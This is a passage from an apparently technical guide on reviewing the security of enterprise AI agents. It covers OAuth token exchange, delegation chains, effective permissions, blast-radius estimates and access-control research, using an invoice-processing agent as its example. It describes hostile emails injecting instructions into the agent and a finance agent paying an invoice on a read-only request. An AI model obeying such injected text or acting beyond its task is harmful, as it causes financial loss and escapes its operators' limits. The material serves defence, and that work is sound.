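*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, calls this kind of event an "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. In such an incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The limits can be implicit, so an operator needn't have forbidden the action in writing.

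The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A customer could use the definition to set the vendor's reporting duties, but would need to add a clause covering prompt injection, because the definition excludes anything an adversary directed.

### Assumptions to replace

An agent's range of actions may expand between yearly reviews, even without new code. An administrator might add a payment tool to an agent that a reviewer approved only for reading calendars, or the operator of a tool server might rewrite a tool's description. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend a fresh approval or narrower permissions after each such change.

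The table sets six assumptions of the standard review against the attacks and failures above.

| Assumption of the standard review | What an agent does to it | What to ask instead |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker has to break in or steal a credential | It reads text from strangers, so an email may be enough | Who can put text in front of the agent, and what can it do after reading it? |
| A valid credential means a legitimate request | It can use a valid token for something outside its task | What compares each action with the task, and can it block the action? |
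| The product will behave as it did in the test | It may handle the same invoice differently next time | Which actions are impossible whatever the model outputs? |
| The product and its permissions change slowly | It gains new abilities when someone adds or alters a tool | Which changes require a new approval, and who notices them? |
| People can do only what their own accounts allow | It may act with its own, wider rights for anyone who can send it a request | Whose permissions apply when somebody else gives the agent a task? |
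| Serious harm involves a breach | It can cause a loss within its permissions, with or without an attacker | Must the vendor report harmful actions by the agent when nobody broke in? |

These questions belong beside the standard ones. Somebody can still steal the vendor's stored tokens, and the third column does little to prevent that.

### Whether agents need separate questions

Some practitioners think that talk of new threats distracts companies from an old one. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through inherited access. Centric Consulting's *AI agents aren't creating security problems, they're revealing them* describes how excess access builds up. Managers copy permissions from one employee to the next, people change roles without losing their old access, and staff share files "temporarily" and never review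 them.

The invoice example largely supports this view. The clerk already had permission to edit 4,000 supplier records before anyone proposed an agent, and the attack depends on that access. If the company limited the agent's permissions to those its task requires, the finance system would refuse both requests at step 5.

Even if the company has done exactly that, a hostile email can still lead the agent to draft a payment for goods that nobody received, and someone in a hurry may approve it. That risk comes from letting a model read strangers' text and act on it, not from the clerk's old permissions. The likely loss isn't zero, but it is far smaller than before, so the practitioners are right about where most of the danger lies.

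Inherited access can also be more dangerous once an agent has it. A clerk would need weeks to alter 4,000 supplier records by hand and has no reason to try. Software could make the changes much faster, and Centric Consulting warns that AI can exploit old shortcuts "at machine speed". Ten years of little harm from excess access may therefore be a poor guide to the risk after the company connects an agent.

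The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to handle agent security within their established frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. But they also warn that governance mechanisms designed for people don't always translate to agents, and they add many practices specific to agents. In *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, Hale (2026) similarly wants companies to reframe what they already know, but also to give agents their own identities, controls and accountability.

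The replies to NIST's request support the same conclusion. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents present novel security threats and that fundamental security principles remain relevant but need adaptation. TPI found that the filings treated agents as categorically different from traditional software, but that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks, which Amazon and Microsoft both supported. Amazon Web Services' *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* calls agents a "qualitative shift" in how software operates.

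This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because respondents chose to reply and many of them sell agents or products to secure them. A company that sells agent security has a reason to call the threats new, while one that already complies with NIST's frameworks has a reason to want them extended rather than replaced. Surapani and colleagues are more persuasive because they concede that none of the underlying principles is new, even though they propose a new architecture for controlling agents. They argue that the novelty is in the combination of features, including a model that plans unpredictably, tools that change, and untrusted text that influences the model's decisions.

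The dispute is therefore mostly about which review should include the added questions. A second review by a separate AI team would probably be a mistake, since that team may not know why the clerk's finance role is so broad or who could narrow it. The existing review can include them, preferably starting with questions on the intake form about whether the agent reads email from outside and can submit payments.

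## Questions about delegation: whose authority the agent uses

Once the intake form shows that the invoice agent will read outside email and prepare payments, the reviewer needs to find out whose authority it will use. The agent could work under the clerk's identity, its own account, or a credential that names both. The draft payment might look the same in all three cases, but the choice affects which requests the finance system can refuse and how much an investigator can find out if a payment goes wrong.

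### Three arrangements for the invoice agent

In impersonation, the agent acts with the clerk's identity, so the receiving system cannot tell the two apart. In on-behalf-of delegation, the credential names both the clerk and the agent acting for the clerk. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, draws the same distinction and points out that impersonation can be limited too. For example, the company could let an agent impersonate the clerk for only ten minutes, or only to read purchase orders. The remaining option is to give the agent its own service account.

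| Arrangement | Identity the finance system receives | Log entry for a draft payment | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent impersonates the clerk | The clerk | "Clerk drafted payment" | A dishonest clerk who blames the agent, or anyone at the vendor who can use the clerk's credential |
| The agent uses its own service account | The agent | "Invoice agent drafted payment" | Any employee who can send the agent a task, including one with no payment rights |
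| The agent acts on the clerk's behalf | The clerk and the agent | "Invoice agent drafted payment for clerk" | The clerk, within the limits the company sets for the two together |

A stranger with a well-written email could mislead the agent under any of these arrangements, because none of them changes what the model reads.

Impersonation is often the quickest arrangement to set up. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes cases that members of its working group reported. At private equity firms, AI assistants signed in to email and SharePoint with partners' credentials to research mergers. At insurers, agents decided claims while signed in as human adjusters. Investigators can't tell from the logs in such cases whether the person or the agent acted. A clerk might have to answer for a payment the agent made, or could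 falsely blame the agent for a payment they made themselves.

An agent can impersonate someone without being given that person's password. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes agents that employees run on their own computers under their local accounts, which lets the agents use those employees' identities and broad access. Agents that operate a web browser cause a similar problem, and South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish their actions from the user's.

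An ordinary OAuth grant falls in between. The token may contain an identifier for the application that requested it, and a finance system that logs this identifier would show that the vendor's application drafted the payment. But the identifier may cover everything the vendor runs, and many systems don't log it in a useful way. South found that an agent's call often looks the same in logs as the user's own.

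A service account solves that problem, but the log no longer shows who made the request. It also lets a trainee use the agent's payment rights, as in the earlier example, unless something checks the trainee's own rights first. That check gets harder when several clerks with different permissions share one agent. According to South, no popular protocol supports this kind of sharing.

On-behalf-of delegation gives the best record of the three. It shows that the agent had authority to act for the clerk, but not that the clerk asked for this payment. If a hostile email led to the draft, the log entry would still name the clerk and the agent. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want logs to separate human intent from agent execution. For the invoice agent, each log entry should therefore also identify the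 task and the email the agent was working on.

Few companies seem to treat agents as identities in their own right. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which 21.9% of organisations do so and 45.6% run agents on shared API keys. The figures are second-hand, so they are better evidence of a pattern than of its exact size.

### Token exchange, step by step

Token exchange, also known as RFC 8693, is the standard OAuth method for trading one token for another, and it can produce a token that names both the clerk and the agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, approved it as a "Proposed Standard". Despite the name, this means that it is a standard and no longer a draft. In the invoice example, an exchange could go like this:

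1. The clerk connects the agent, and the company's sign-in service issues a token about the clerk, known as the subject token. It can include a "may_act" claim that names the agent as allowed to act for the clerk.
2. The agent gets a token about itself, known as the actor token.
3. The vendor's server sends both tokens to the sign-in service. It asks for a new token for the finance system and lists the scopes it wants.
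4. The sign-in service checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this clerk.
5. The sign-in service issues the new token. If the scopes differ from those the vendor asked for, its reply has to list them.
6. The agent presents the new token to the finance system.

A vendor could truthfully claim to support token exchange and still have its agent impersonate the clerk. The actor token in step 2 is optional, and a request without one can only produce impersonation. Even if the vendor sends one, the sign-in service may issue a new token that doesn't name the agent. A reviewer should therefore ask to see a decoded token.

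Jones and colleagues also leave it to each deployment whether the software requesting the exchange must prove its own identity. Without that proof, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others. The request in step 3 can also cover more than the vendor intended, because the requested scopes apply to every target system in the request. If the vendor requests "read" and "draft" for both mail and finance, it is also requesting permission to draft emails. Separate requests for each system avoid this.

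The new token might contain the following, with invented names and scopes:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://finance.company.example",
  "exp": 1796634600,
  "scope": "purchase_orders.read payments.draft",
  "sub": "clerk@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent@vendor.example"
  }
}
```

Each line is a claim. "iss" is the sign-in service that issued the token, "aud" is the system it is for, and "exp" is its expiry time, here 09:10 UTC on 7 December 2026. The outer "sub", short for subject, is the clerk. The "act" claim identifies the actor, which is the agent. Before the finance system carries out a request, it should check that:

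- the sign-in service issued the token and nobody has altered it
- the token is for this finance system and hasn't expired
- the scopes cover the request
- the clerk's own account allows the request
- the company lets this agent do this for the clerk

With this token, the attack on the invoice agent described earlier would fail at the third check, even if the finance system ignores "act". The finance system could also use the actor's name to apply further rules, such as a ban on any agent changing bank details, whatever its token allows. However, Jones and colleagues leave such rules to each deployment, so a finance system can accept the token without having any rule about agents.

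### When the agent hands work to another agent

A delegation chain is the sequence of grants from a person to an agent and on to further agents or services. Suppose the invoice agent passes part of its work to a matching agent, which compares invoices with purchase orders. The matching agent can exchange the token it receives for one of its own:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
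  "aud": "https://finance.company.example",
  "exp": 1796634600,
  "scope": "purchase_orders.read",
  "sub": "clerk@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "matching-agent@vendor.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-agent@vendor.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request, and the most deeply nested actor acted first. So the clerk gave authority to the invoice agent, which passed some of it to the matching agent. An agent that exchanges a token twice, perhaps to narrow its scope for another system, can appear twice in the list.

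Under the standard, earlier actors are informational only. When the finance system decides whether to allow a request, it must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. If the company had suspended the invoice agent after an incident, the finance system could not refuse this request on the ground that the invoice agent appears in the chain; the sign-in service would have to refuse the exchange earlier. A complete chain in a log is therefore useful to an investigator, but it doesn't prove that anyone checked each link.

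Earlier actors in the chain can't limit what the current one does, so each new token must contain the right limits. Otsuka and colleagues require each step to narrow the permitted actions, and Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, also require authority to narrow along the chain. In practice, each grant only has to be no wider than the previous one, since the next agent may need the same single permission. If every step follows this rule, no agent in the chain can do anything the first grant didn't allow.

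Jones and colleagues don't impose this rule. They suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse, but in both their worked examples the new token has the same scopes as the old one. They also don't tie the new token's lifetime to the old one's. A sign-in service could follow the standard and still give the matching agent all the access the invoice agent had, for longer.

### A read-only task that reaches an agent able to pay

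Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent which purchase orders from a paper supplier still have no invoice. To answer, the agent only needs to read the mailbox and the purchase orders. But the vendor sends every request for the finance system through a single finance agent, which also submits payments for other customers.

The invoice agent forwards the clerk's question to the finance agent, along with the supplier's latest email. The email is a genuine reminder that $9,400 is overdue, and it asks for payment today. The finance agent treats the reminder as part of its task and pays, even though the clerk only asked a question and no one attacked the system.

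One possible cause is the exchange between the two agents. The sign-in service may have given the finance agent every permission listed in its registration without looking at the token it received. It should have granted only the permissions that appear in both:

```
{read orders}  ∩  {read orders, draft payments, submit payments}  =  {read orders}
```

With that rule, the finance system would reject the payment no matter how the finance agent interpreted the email. If the agent requested a token with broader permissions, the sign-in service would deny that request too.

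The other possible cause is that the finance agent used its own service account at the company instead of the token it received. Token exchange can't prevent this because no exchange takes place. The company would have to remove the account's payment rights or require separate agents for lookups and payments. This cause may be easier to overlook because the vendor could show the reviewer a correctly narrowed token that the finance agent never uses.

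One test covers both causes. In a test system, the vendor gives the invoice agent a question that requires only read access, then has the finance agent try to draft a payment. The system should refuse, because even drafting a payment goes beyond answering the question.

A reviewer may prefer to block onward delegation. If the company controls the sign-in service, it can refuse token exchanges by any agent it hasn't approved. This doesn't stop the invoice agent from giving its own token to another program on the vendor's servers, because an ordinary token works for whoever holds it. The finance system would then log that program's actions as the invoice agent's. The company can make this sharing harder by tying the token to a cryptographic key that only the invoice agent holds. But the invoice agent could still describe the task to an agent that has its own credentials, so the contract should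 also require the vendor to get approval before it adds another agent.

### Which of this is a standard, and what products support

Token exchange is an approved standard, but much of the other work on agent delegation is still at the proposal stage. Otsuka and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no deployed standard lets a system verify a chain of delegations.

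South recommended in October 2025 that on-behalf-of delegation replace impersonation, and judged existing methods sufficient for an agent that works within one company's systems while the user is present. The invoice agent would run on a vendor's servers and could work while the clerk was away, so it may well fall outside that case. South also compared ways to narrow an agent's authority. Requesting a new token from a sign-in service each time keeps control in one place but takes longer. Some newer token formats let the holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer, but those tokens are harder to revoke.

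NIST's project on agent identity, run by its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), is at an earlier stage. In the February concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to handle on-behalf-of delegation. The paper is a draft outline for the project and gives no implementation instructions, so a reviewer should ask any vendor that advertises compliance with it what that means. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE summarizes those comments and invites more in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

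Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its current specification, *Authorization* (2026), makes authorization optional. MCP servers that use it must reject tokens that weren't issued for them and must not forward the tokens clients send them. The specification doesn't list token exchange among the standards it builds on, so a connector can comply without identifying the calling agent to the finance system.

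The ban on passing tokens along addresses a real fault. The developers of an MCP server for Nextcloud, a file-sharing product, recorded in *Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance* that their software had sent tokens meant for itself straight to Nextcloud. They planned to fix this by using a token valid at both systems by default and offering token exchange as an option. If a connector is said to support token exchange, a reviewer should therefore check whether it is switched on.

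Companies can also let administrators decide centrally who may connect to which MCP server, using an extension described in Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. The extension relies on a proposed token type called an ID-JAG. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, explains the ID-JAG as a short-lived signed statement from the customer's sign-in service that a given user may let a given application access a given system with certain scopes. The application exchanges this statement for an access token.

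Two further drafts deal with the actor claim. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors across several kinds of token, and a way for systems to signal that they support it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve the chain of actors from one token exchange to the next. Some would let a system verify the chain cryptographically, and some would hide parts of it for privacy.

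| Work | Status | Support in products |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, by Jones and colleagues | IETF standard | Available, but a product may leave it off or omit the agent's name |
| MCP authorization, by Model Context Protocol | Published specification, version of 28 July 2026 | MCP is in wide use, but authorization is optional |
| Enterprise-managed authorization, by Model Context Protocol | Stable extension to MCP | Anthropic, Microsoft, Okta and a growing number of MCP servers |
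| ID-JAG tokens, as described by WorkOS | Draft that an IETF working group has adopted | The same products, through the MCP extension |
| Actor profile, by McGuinness | One person's draft, due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless renewed | Too early to rely on |
| Verifiable chains, by Prasad and colleagues | Draft by four individuals, due to expire on 17 December 2026 unless renewed | Too early to rely on |
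| Concept paper, by Booth and colleagues | Draft that asks for comments | Nothing to support yet |
| White paper, by South | Recommendations | Some vendors sell agent identities, which often don't work with each other |

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, so a vendor that says it implements an IETF draft may have implemented a proposal that nobody else has adopted.

The enterprise extension has the clearest commercial support among the newer proposals. It became stable on 18 June 2026, according to *EMA Readiness*. WorkOS lists MCP servers for products such as Asana, Atlassian, Notion and Slack, and names Okta as the only sign-in service supported at launch. The list includes no finance systems, so the example company might not be able to use the extension for the connection where mistakes would do the most damage. The extension is also off by default. According to Model Context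 Protocol, support varies between applications.

### If the finance system ignores the agent's name

This care over tokens may achieve little if the finance system reads only the clerk's name, and many receiving systems probably do just that. South describes existing systems that aren't built to recognise agents. McGuinness proposes a way to signal support for actor claims, which suggests that there isn't already a common one.

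The objection is largely right about the actor claim. It is weaker against token exchange as a whole, because a finance system that ignores the agent's name may still enforce the narrower scopes. The reviewer can test whether the system records the agent by having the clerk draft one payment by hand and another through the agent, then asking an administrator to compare the two log entries. If the entries differ only in time and amount, the company can't rely on the finance system to identify the agent.

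The simplest remedy is usually the narrow service account suggested earlier, which can only read purchase orders and draft payments. The agent can put the clerk's name and a task number in each draft, where the person who approves payments will see them. The company then has to trust the vendor's software to enter the right name, but it can check a sample of drafts against the vendor's logs. This would be safer than an on-behalf-of token that the finance system treats as the clerk's own.

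The agent may need delegated access to the mail system rather than a service account, because a service account's permission there could cover every mailbox in the company, much as Files.Read.All does for files.

A company with more money to spend can put a gateway in front of the finance system. South describes gateways that read both identities from a token, log them, and replace the token with the simple API key that an older system expects. The gateway can also refuse requests that a particular agent shouldn't make. This works only if the agent has no other way into the finance system. The finance system's own log may still show only the gateway's key, so both logs need to record the same request number.

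Until products improve, the contract can fill some of the gap. It can require the vendor to record the user, the agent, any sub-agent and the triggering email for every action, and to hand over those records within a day if the company asks.

### Who agreed, and to what

An agent may act "on behalf of the clerk" without the clerk's agreement, because an administrator may have agreed for everyone. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that asking each user for consent is the wrong model for a company's outside applications. This is reasonable, since an administrator is better placed to judge a list of scopes. But the token would still name the clerk, and the logs would attribute the agent's work to someone who might not know the agent exists. The company should at least tell employees when an agent can act in their name and let them see what it has done.

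The reviewer should also check separately whether the user agreed to unattended work. A clerk who agrees to "help with my invoices" may expect the agent to work only when asked, not during the clerk's two-week holiday. Jones and colleagues expect a token exchange to return a refresh token mainly when work must continue without the user, and they want each deployment to document when it issues one. In MCP, an application can request the "offline_access" scope when it wants a refresh token. If a request includes that scope, the reviewer should ask which tasks need it.

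Permissions can also grow after the review. When an MCP server refuses a call because the token lacks a scope, an application that acts for a user should normally request a new token with the old scopes plus the missing one. A user who sees the resulting prompt in the middle of a task may well accept it. If an administrator has already approved the wider scopes, the user might not see a prompt.

### Delegation questions for the review

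| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity does each connected system receive when the agent acts? | A decoded token with its signature removed, and log entries for the same action by the clerk and by the agent | The entries look the same, and the vendor has no record that separates them |
| Who consented to the access, for which employees and with which scopes? | The sign-in service's record of the grant, with the approver, date, scopes and groups | Nobody can name the approver, or the clerk gave the vendor a password |
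| Does the consent cover work while the clerk is away? | A list of unattended tasks that the approver has signed, and the log of one such task | The agent can act unattended, and the approver believed it worked only on request |
| Whose permissions apply when somebody else gives the agent a task? | A test in which a trainee without payment rights asks for a draft payment | The agent drafts it |
| Which other agents or services can receive work from this one, and can the company block them? | A complete list, the setting that blocks further delegation, and a log of a refused attempt | The vendor can't provide the list, or can add an agent without approval |
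| What stops each onward grant from being wider than the one before? | A read-only test task in which a sub-agent tries to draft a payment, with the resulting refusal | The draft succeeds, or the only limit is an instruction to the model |
| Can the company trace a payment back to the person, agents and email behind it? | A complete trace of one test payment, with matching request numbers in the vendor's and the company's logs | The trace ends at "the agent", or at a clerk who never made the request |

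## Questions about privilege: what the agent can reach and do

Even if the finance system can identify that the invoice agent is acting for the clerk, the reviewer needs to know how much the agent can do there. Vendors usually answer with the list of scopes their product requests, which is a reasonable starting point but can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### What a list of scopes leaves out

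One scope can permit dozens of operations, including some the product never uses. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the fewest their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but its scopes permitted 50 operations where 32 would have been enough, and it could change and delete email. Its calendar connector could perform 12 operations and needed five. Claude's Gmail and calendar connectors requested nothing extra, although its Google Drive connector had an optional scope for changing and deleting files. The study found six over-privileged connectors in all. The two companies may have changed these connectors since, but a reviewer who sees only "read" tools in a product should still check what its token permits.

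Scope names can mislead too. In Outlook, Mail.Read looks like a subset of Mail.ReadWrite, but Zhu and colleagues found that it isn't one.

A delegated scope's reach also depends on the user's own rights. Ibrahim and Li point out that the scope doesn't define those rights. The same scope for submitting payments would let the clerk's agent pay up to $10,000 at a time but could let a finance director's agent pay far more.

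An ordinary permission scope doesn't limit who an agent can email. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send a summary only to Alice. The system issues a general credential for sending mail, so the agent could also send the summary to Bob.

### Calculating effective permissions

Effective permissions are what an agent can really do once user rights, scopes and enforced policies are combined. Where a system can also enforce the limits of the task, those belong in the calculation:

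```
effective permissions =
    user's rights ∩ granted scopes ∩ enforced policy ∩ task limits
```

Each set contains concrete requests, such as "pay this supplier $9,400", and a request succeeds only if it is in every set. If the agent uses a service account, the account's rights replace the user's. A rule counts as enforced only if some system applies it whatever the model outputs, so instructions in the prompt and statements in the company's security policy don't count. If nothing enforces the task limits, the reviewer should leave that set out.

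| | Before narrowing | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's rights | Read three mailboxes and purchase orders, edit 4,000 supplier records, draft payments, submit up to $10,000 each | The same |
| Granted scopes | All mail the clerk can open, full use of the finance system | All mail the clerk can open, read purchase orders, draft payments |
| Enforced policy | Nothing beyond the clerk's own limits | The mail system lets the agent into the invoice mailbox only |
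| Task limits | None | Drafts only against an open purchase order, if the finance system can check this |
| Effective permissions | Everything the clerk can do | Read one mailbox and purchase orders, draft payments against open orders |

The company can restrict the agent's access without restricting the clerk, who may have good reasons to edit supplier records. In this example, the mail scope covers every mailbox the clerk can open, so the mail system has to limit the agent to the invoice mailbox. If the mail system has no such setting, the company could instead give the agent a separate account that can open only that mailbox.

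The calculation applies to one credential at a time. An agent with two credentials can do anything that either allows, so a forgotten service account with payment rights, perhaps from a pilot, would undo all the narrowing in the table.

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, which arguments the agent may use, how much data the tool returns, and what the agent may hand to a sub-agent. Reviews often check only the first. But a necessary tool can still give the model data it doesn't need, as when a purchase-order lookup also returns the supplier's bank details.

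A vendor's assurance that its agent "only has the draft tool" is incomplete. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a June 2026 audit, found that common agent frameworks control which tools an agent gets but don't, by default, authorise each call. The better test is to present the agent's credential to a test copy of the finance system, without going through the vendor's tools, and try to edit a supplier record. If the edit succeeds, only the lack of an editing tool was preventing the agent from changing supplier records.

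### Identity and privilege abuse in OWASP's lists

Vendors and auditors often refer to the risk lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP's (2025) top ten for agentic applications, published in December, includes identity and privilege abuse as ASI03. OWASP summarizes this risk as leaked credentials letting agents operate far beyond their intended scope.

Besides leaks, the category covers confused deputies, credentials that an agent keeps from one session to the next, and permissions that change between the check and the action, according to Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*. Auth0 sells sign-in software, but its example is fair. A finance executive asks an agent to check today's meetings and gives it a token that also opens all their email and every document in their Drive. *OWASP ASI03*, from another vendor, PointGuard AI, adds attackers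 who register a fake agent under a name such as "Admin Helper" so that other agents trust it.

A reviewer who labels a finding "ASI03" therefore still has to identify what to fix. An older OWASP entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, is more helpful because it gives three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The invoice agent would have all three if it had a tool for editing suppliers, a token that permits the edits, and nobody who has to approve them. Excessive agency was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications and is third on the 2026 list, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* links the growing concern to agents that can use outside tools and systems.

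### How much the agent could lose

Effective permissions describe actions, but to compare agents, a company also needs to know the consequences of those actions. OpenAI's enterprise guide offers three measures. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before an independent person or system has to make a decision.

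For the invoice agent, suppose it can submit 30 payments an hour, or one every two minutes. Before narrowing, the sum is simple:

```
30 payments an hour × $10,000 = $300,000 an hour
```

If the agent started sending payments at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody noticed until 9 a.m. on Monday, it could send $18.9 million in those 63 hours, as long as the account held that much and the bank didn't intervene. A cap of $50,000 per calendar day in the finance system would reduce this to $200,000, because the period includes parts of four days.

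The figure of $300,000 an hour excludes losses from changes to supplier records. If an agent changed suppliers' bank details overnight, it wouldn't need to make any payments itself. The company's next ordinary payment run would send the money to the new accounts, approved by people whose limits may be well above $10,000. A reviewer who removed the agent's ability to make payments but not its ability to edit supplier records could leave the larger potential loss unaddressed.

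| Measure | Before narrowing | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Three mailboxes, purchase orders, supplier records and payments | One mailbox, purchase orders and payment drafts |
| Effective blast radius | Stolen or misdirected payments until someone notices, and exposure of three mailboxes | False drafts that an approver might pass, and exposure of one mailbox and the purchase orders |
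| Maximum completed effect | $300,000 an hour, plus changed bank details | Unpaid drafts |

With draft-only authority and a sound, independent approval step, the agent can't send anything on its own. The step is independent only if the agent can't carry out the approval itself, which it could if its token also worked for the clerk's "submit" button. Approval doesn't protect data the agent has already read. In OpenAI's example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, a person may stop the reply, but the agent has still read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route. The next section considers how well people review what an agent gives them to approve.

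A cap can also fail when several agents share it. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is given a task to buy one item and splits it between two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company gets two items. Similarly, three copies of the invoice agent could spend $150,000 a day if each kept its own count toward the $50,000 cap. The finance system has to keep the shared total and, before each payment, check it against the cap and reserve the amount in a single step.

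A related problem is that retrying a payment after a timeout can pay it twice, because the first attempt may have gone through. Conventional software can repeat the request with the same identifier, so the receiving system can detect the duplicate. But Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may make a new plan after a timeout and split the payment or use another tool. For invoices, the finance system should therefore also check whether it has already paid an invoice with that number from that supplier.

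### Permissions that are harmful together

The earlier example of an agent that reads about contract talks and then emails the details outside the company involved two permissions that are harmful together. OpenAI recommends testing for such combinations, and some others matter for finance agents:

- changing a supplier's bank details and drafting payments, because the approver sees a familiar name and an ordinary amount
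- adding suppliers and drafting payments, which allows payments to a company that doesn't exist
- opening web links and reading a mailbox that receives password-reset emails, which could give the agent access to somebody else's account

Accountants already split each of the first two pairs between employees. The clerk in the example can both edit supplier records and submit payments, which an auditor would probably question even without an agent.

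An agent's ability to send data out of the company is easy to miss because the permission may have another name. The agent could send data through a calendar invitation to an outside guest, a public link to a file, a comment in a supplier's portal or a web request with the data in its URL.

Ten permissions make 45 pairs, which a reviewer can go through in an afternoon. Enforcing a ban on a pair is harder, since an agent could use the two permissions days apart, reading a contract on Monday and sending it on Thursday. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a list of prohibited combinations, along with a maximum set of permissions for each role and a classifier that identifies what the task needs. *AGENTCAP* (2026) tested a system that issues permissions while an agent runs, and the system blocked both of the prohibited combinations in the paper's scenario.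 Two cases show that the idea can work, but not how often. For the invoice agent, it is simpler to remove the permission to send mail, which it doesn't need.

### Power from approving someone else's access

Suppose the company also runs an agent that handles access requests. This agent can give the invoice agent access to another mailbox. Yet reviewers checking its permissions would find no sensitive data, because it can't open invoices itself.

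Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls this gatekeeping and argues that least privilege misses it. Least privilege covers what an identity can access. Parisel's "least autonomy" also covers what could happen when an agent's permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence. One agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages.

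A reviewer can look for two patterns. A gatekeeper may influence the agent it lets in, and so use access it doesn't have itself. Or the agent that wants access may influence the gatekeeper. Parisel's finance example includes the second pattern, with one agent writing evidence into a review queue and another reading the queue to decide whether to release what the first requested. In the invoice example, a hostile email could lead the invoice agent to write a persuasive reason for opening the contracts mailbox, and the access agent might accept it.

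Parisel also proposes a score for how widely a pair of actions spans the company:

```
d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)
```

D is the depth, in the company's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F increases from 1 to 2 with the resources' sensitivity. In the worked example, a sensitive pair that spans Finance and Engineering has D = 1 and F = 1.75, and scores 0.219. A pair in two different teams within Finance has D = 2 and scores 0.055. The company chooses a threshold, here 0.219, and two agents that can influence each other count as linked only if the widest relevant pair of their actions scores at least that much.

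That threshold would suit a company worried mainly about agents that reach across divisions, but it would miss a common kind of fraud. An agent that adds suppliers and an agent that drafts payments could together create a false supplier and prepare a payment to it. If both worked entirely within Finance, they would score too low to be linked. Parisel leaves such local interactions to ordinary access controls, and illustrates the theory with an example but does not test it on working agents. A company with a handful of agents can get most of the benefit by manually listing, for each agent that approves anything, who can write the text it reads before deciding.

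### Research on narrower permissions

Zhou and Zhang sort research on agent access control into four families: deriving rules from the task, handling identity and delegation, checking each action, and controlling where information may go. They place MiniScope mainly in the first family and a system called Progent in the third. CapScope, a newer system for coding agents, combines elements of the first three.

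MiniScope groups an application's operations by OAuth scope and treats a scope that permits more operations as more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, an optimisation program picks the least sensitive set of scopes that covers it, and the user approves any the agent doesn't already have. MiniScope then checks every call and keeps the credentials away from the agent. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the scopes instead, the best commercial models found the smallest set in only 70 to 83% of cases, so a vendor that lets a model choose its own permissions should expect some of them to be unnecessary.

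The smallest set of permissions that a plan needs may still be more than the task needs. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that processes approved records locally with one that sends a larger dataset to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission it has, even though the first plan would complete the task. There may also be no single smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses a cost model to choose a set and doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique. To find out whether an invoice has been paid, an agent might read the ledger or the bank's notification emails. Neither permission contains the other, so someone at the company has to decide which is less harmful.

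*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks both the tool an agent calls and the arguments it passes. For example, a rule might let an agent send Slack messages only to Alice. The system blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate logic program then determines whether each change narrows or expands what the agent may do. Changes that narrow its permissions take effect at once, while those that expand them need approval.

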